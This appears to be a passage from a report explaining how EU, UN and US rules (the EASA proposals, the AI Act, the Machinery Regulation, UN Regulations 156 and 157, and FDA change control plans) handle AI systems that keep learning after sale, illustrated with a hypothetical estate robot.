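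EASA has since started to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that EASA expects to extend the rules to reinforcement learning and generative models later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. The specifications were therefore still not final in September 2026.

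In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. EASA's announcement doesn't mention online learning. Guidance on reinforcement learning wouldn't by itself let an aircraft keep learning in service, because a developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it. In a September paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking how an operator will detect data drift and falling performance, but gives no procedure for approving a model that changes itself.

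### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law and covers systems that learn after sale. It defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026). The main technical duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in products that need an independent assessment under certain EU product laws.

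If a high-risk system continues to learn in service, Article 15 requires its developer to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The estate robot's neglected meadow is an example of such a feedback loop. Article 15 also requires suitable countermeasures but doesn't specify them. The manufacturer could send the robot along neglected routes under supervision, or have people label samples of the ground it avoids.

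Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. The amended Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to Osborne Clarke's copy, this definition is the same as in the original 2024 Act.

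For systems that keep learning, Article 43 adds that a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The exemption covers changes to the system "and its performance", which suggests that it isn't enough to describe the learning algorithm and leave the results open.

For the estate robot, the documentation might describe the nightly updates, the safety case's 0.1 limit on score changes, and how accurate the updated model must remain on ponds, mud and grass. An entry that allowed the robot to "adapt to local conditions" would give no information about its later performance. An unplanned change that doesn't affect compliance or purpose isn't a substantial modification either, but the manufacturer would need evidence that the change has no such effect. If the robot updates every second, it will be driving with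 the new model before anyone can gather that evidence.

The design of the rest of the robot may also affect which duties apply. Under the Act, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The 2026 amendment adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A terrain model that only saves energy doesn't have that purpose, but it could still count as a safety component if a wrong score could send the robot into a person or a bog. If fixed controls keep the robot safe whatever the scores, the manufacturer has a better argument that the model is not a safety component.

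The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

### Why cars and aircraft follow other rules

The AI Act lists these product laws in Sections A and B of its Annex I. The laws for cars and aircraft are in Section B, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly, and Articles 15 and 43 do not. Instead, the Act amends those laws so that the EU must take the technical requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules for cars or aircraft. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to those requirements.

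The duty to control feedback loops (Article 15) is one of these technical requirements, but the exemption for changes determined in advance (Article 43) is in a different part of the Act. Aviation rules could therefore include the duty without the exemption, so an aircraft manufacturer can't assume that the exemption applies to its products.

The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but the amendment lets the European Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where the product's own law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which products and requirements are affected.

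### Mobile robots and other machinery

The estate robot is a machine, so the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is the most relevant product law. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. The 2024 version of the AI Act placed machinery in Section A. The July 2026 regulation amends both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, so a manufacturer needs the current text of each.

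The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires manufacturers to involve an independent assessment body if a component that performs a safety function has "self-evolving" behaviour that uses machine learning. The same applies to a learning safety system built into a larger machine, although the body then assesses only that system. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which leaves room for dispute about whether the term covers models that developers train once and then freeze.

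The Regulation also sets design requirements:

- The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space.
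- The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

These requirements don't prohibit learning, but they favour designs with fixed limits. A surveyed boundary that the estate robot's terrain model can't alter fits the movement-space rule. The rule on settings is harder to satisfy at the edge of the bog, where even a small update could allow the robot onto soft ground. Requiring a person's approval for such changes would be one way to comply.

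The Regulation also requires a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. "Upload" suggests that somebody installs a finished version. A robot that changed its safety software every second would produce 28,800 versions in an eight-hour day, and it is unclear whether each would need a log entry.

### Road vehicles

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. US regulators can order a recall if they find a safety defect, but manufacturers don't need their approval for each software update.

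UN Regulation No. 156 governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates. Before releasing an update, it must assess whether it affects an approved function or the vehicle's safety. If the update changes the basis for the approval, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority. It must also be able to identify the approved software on each vehicle and check that nobody has altered it.

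Central retraining fits this system well because each release is a single tested version, but learning on board does not fit. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings the software to a new version, including changes to its configuration parameters. If 1,000 cars each retrained their own path predictor, one version number would cover 1,000 different models. The integrity check would also have to distinguish changes made by the learner from changes made by an attacker.

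One possible middle ground is to let a car adjust some values as it drives, within limits that engineers set before approval, as cars have long done with fuel injection settings. A manufacturer could argue that a learned friction estimate is such a value, provided it stays within a tested range. The argument is much weaker for a neural network whose weights determine how the car interprets a junction.

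UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, also relies on identifiable software. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale. This monitoring can show that a new software version is needed, but the requirement doesn't authorise a car to produce one itself.

Two voluntary standards deal more directly with the safety argument. Under *UL 4600*, first published in 2020, developers of autonomous products are expected to maintain a safety case throughout the product's life and to reconsider it when the product changes. *ISO/PAS 8800*, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including monitoring during operation and the evidence needed after retraining. Both help engineers organise evidence for a new version, but neither sets a general limit on how much a model may change before further evidence is needed. Compliance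 with either doesn't replace legal approval.

### Planned changes to medical devices

US medical-device law has the most developed process for approving changes in advance. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's non-binding guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan have three parts. The last column below shows what a similar plan for the estate robot might look like.

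| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer specifies | Possible entry for the estate robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether it is automatic and the same on every device | Each robot retrains a correction nightly, which moves terrain scores by at most 0.1 |
| Modification protocol | Training data, retraining method, tests with pass marks, and update procedure | Train on outcome labels from the day's driving. Keep the old model if the new one fails any test on ponds, mud or grass |
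| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how to control the risks | A small change near the cut-off of 0.5 could open soft ground, so a person must approve any newly opened area |

The guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and that stay within the device's intended use. It allows automatic changes and changes that differ between sites, so a hospital's copy of a program could adapt to the local scanner. But the manufacturer still has to say in advance what will change and what result would be acceptable.

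Open-ended learning fits badly into a plan written in advance because it is most useful in situations nobody anticipated. Suppose the estate robot's plan covers wet leaves and mud but not snow. The manufacturer has no labelled snow images and no pass mark for them, so the plan can't cover the robot learning that snow is safe to cross. The manufacturer could add snow to the plan beforehand, but it would then need snow images before the first winter, and it could use those to train the original model.

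The protocol also requires time for testing, including human checks, between training and use, which is possible with nightly updates but not with updates every second.
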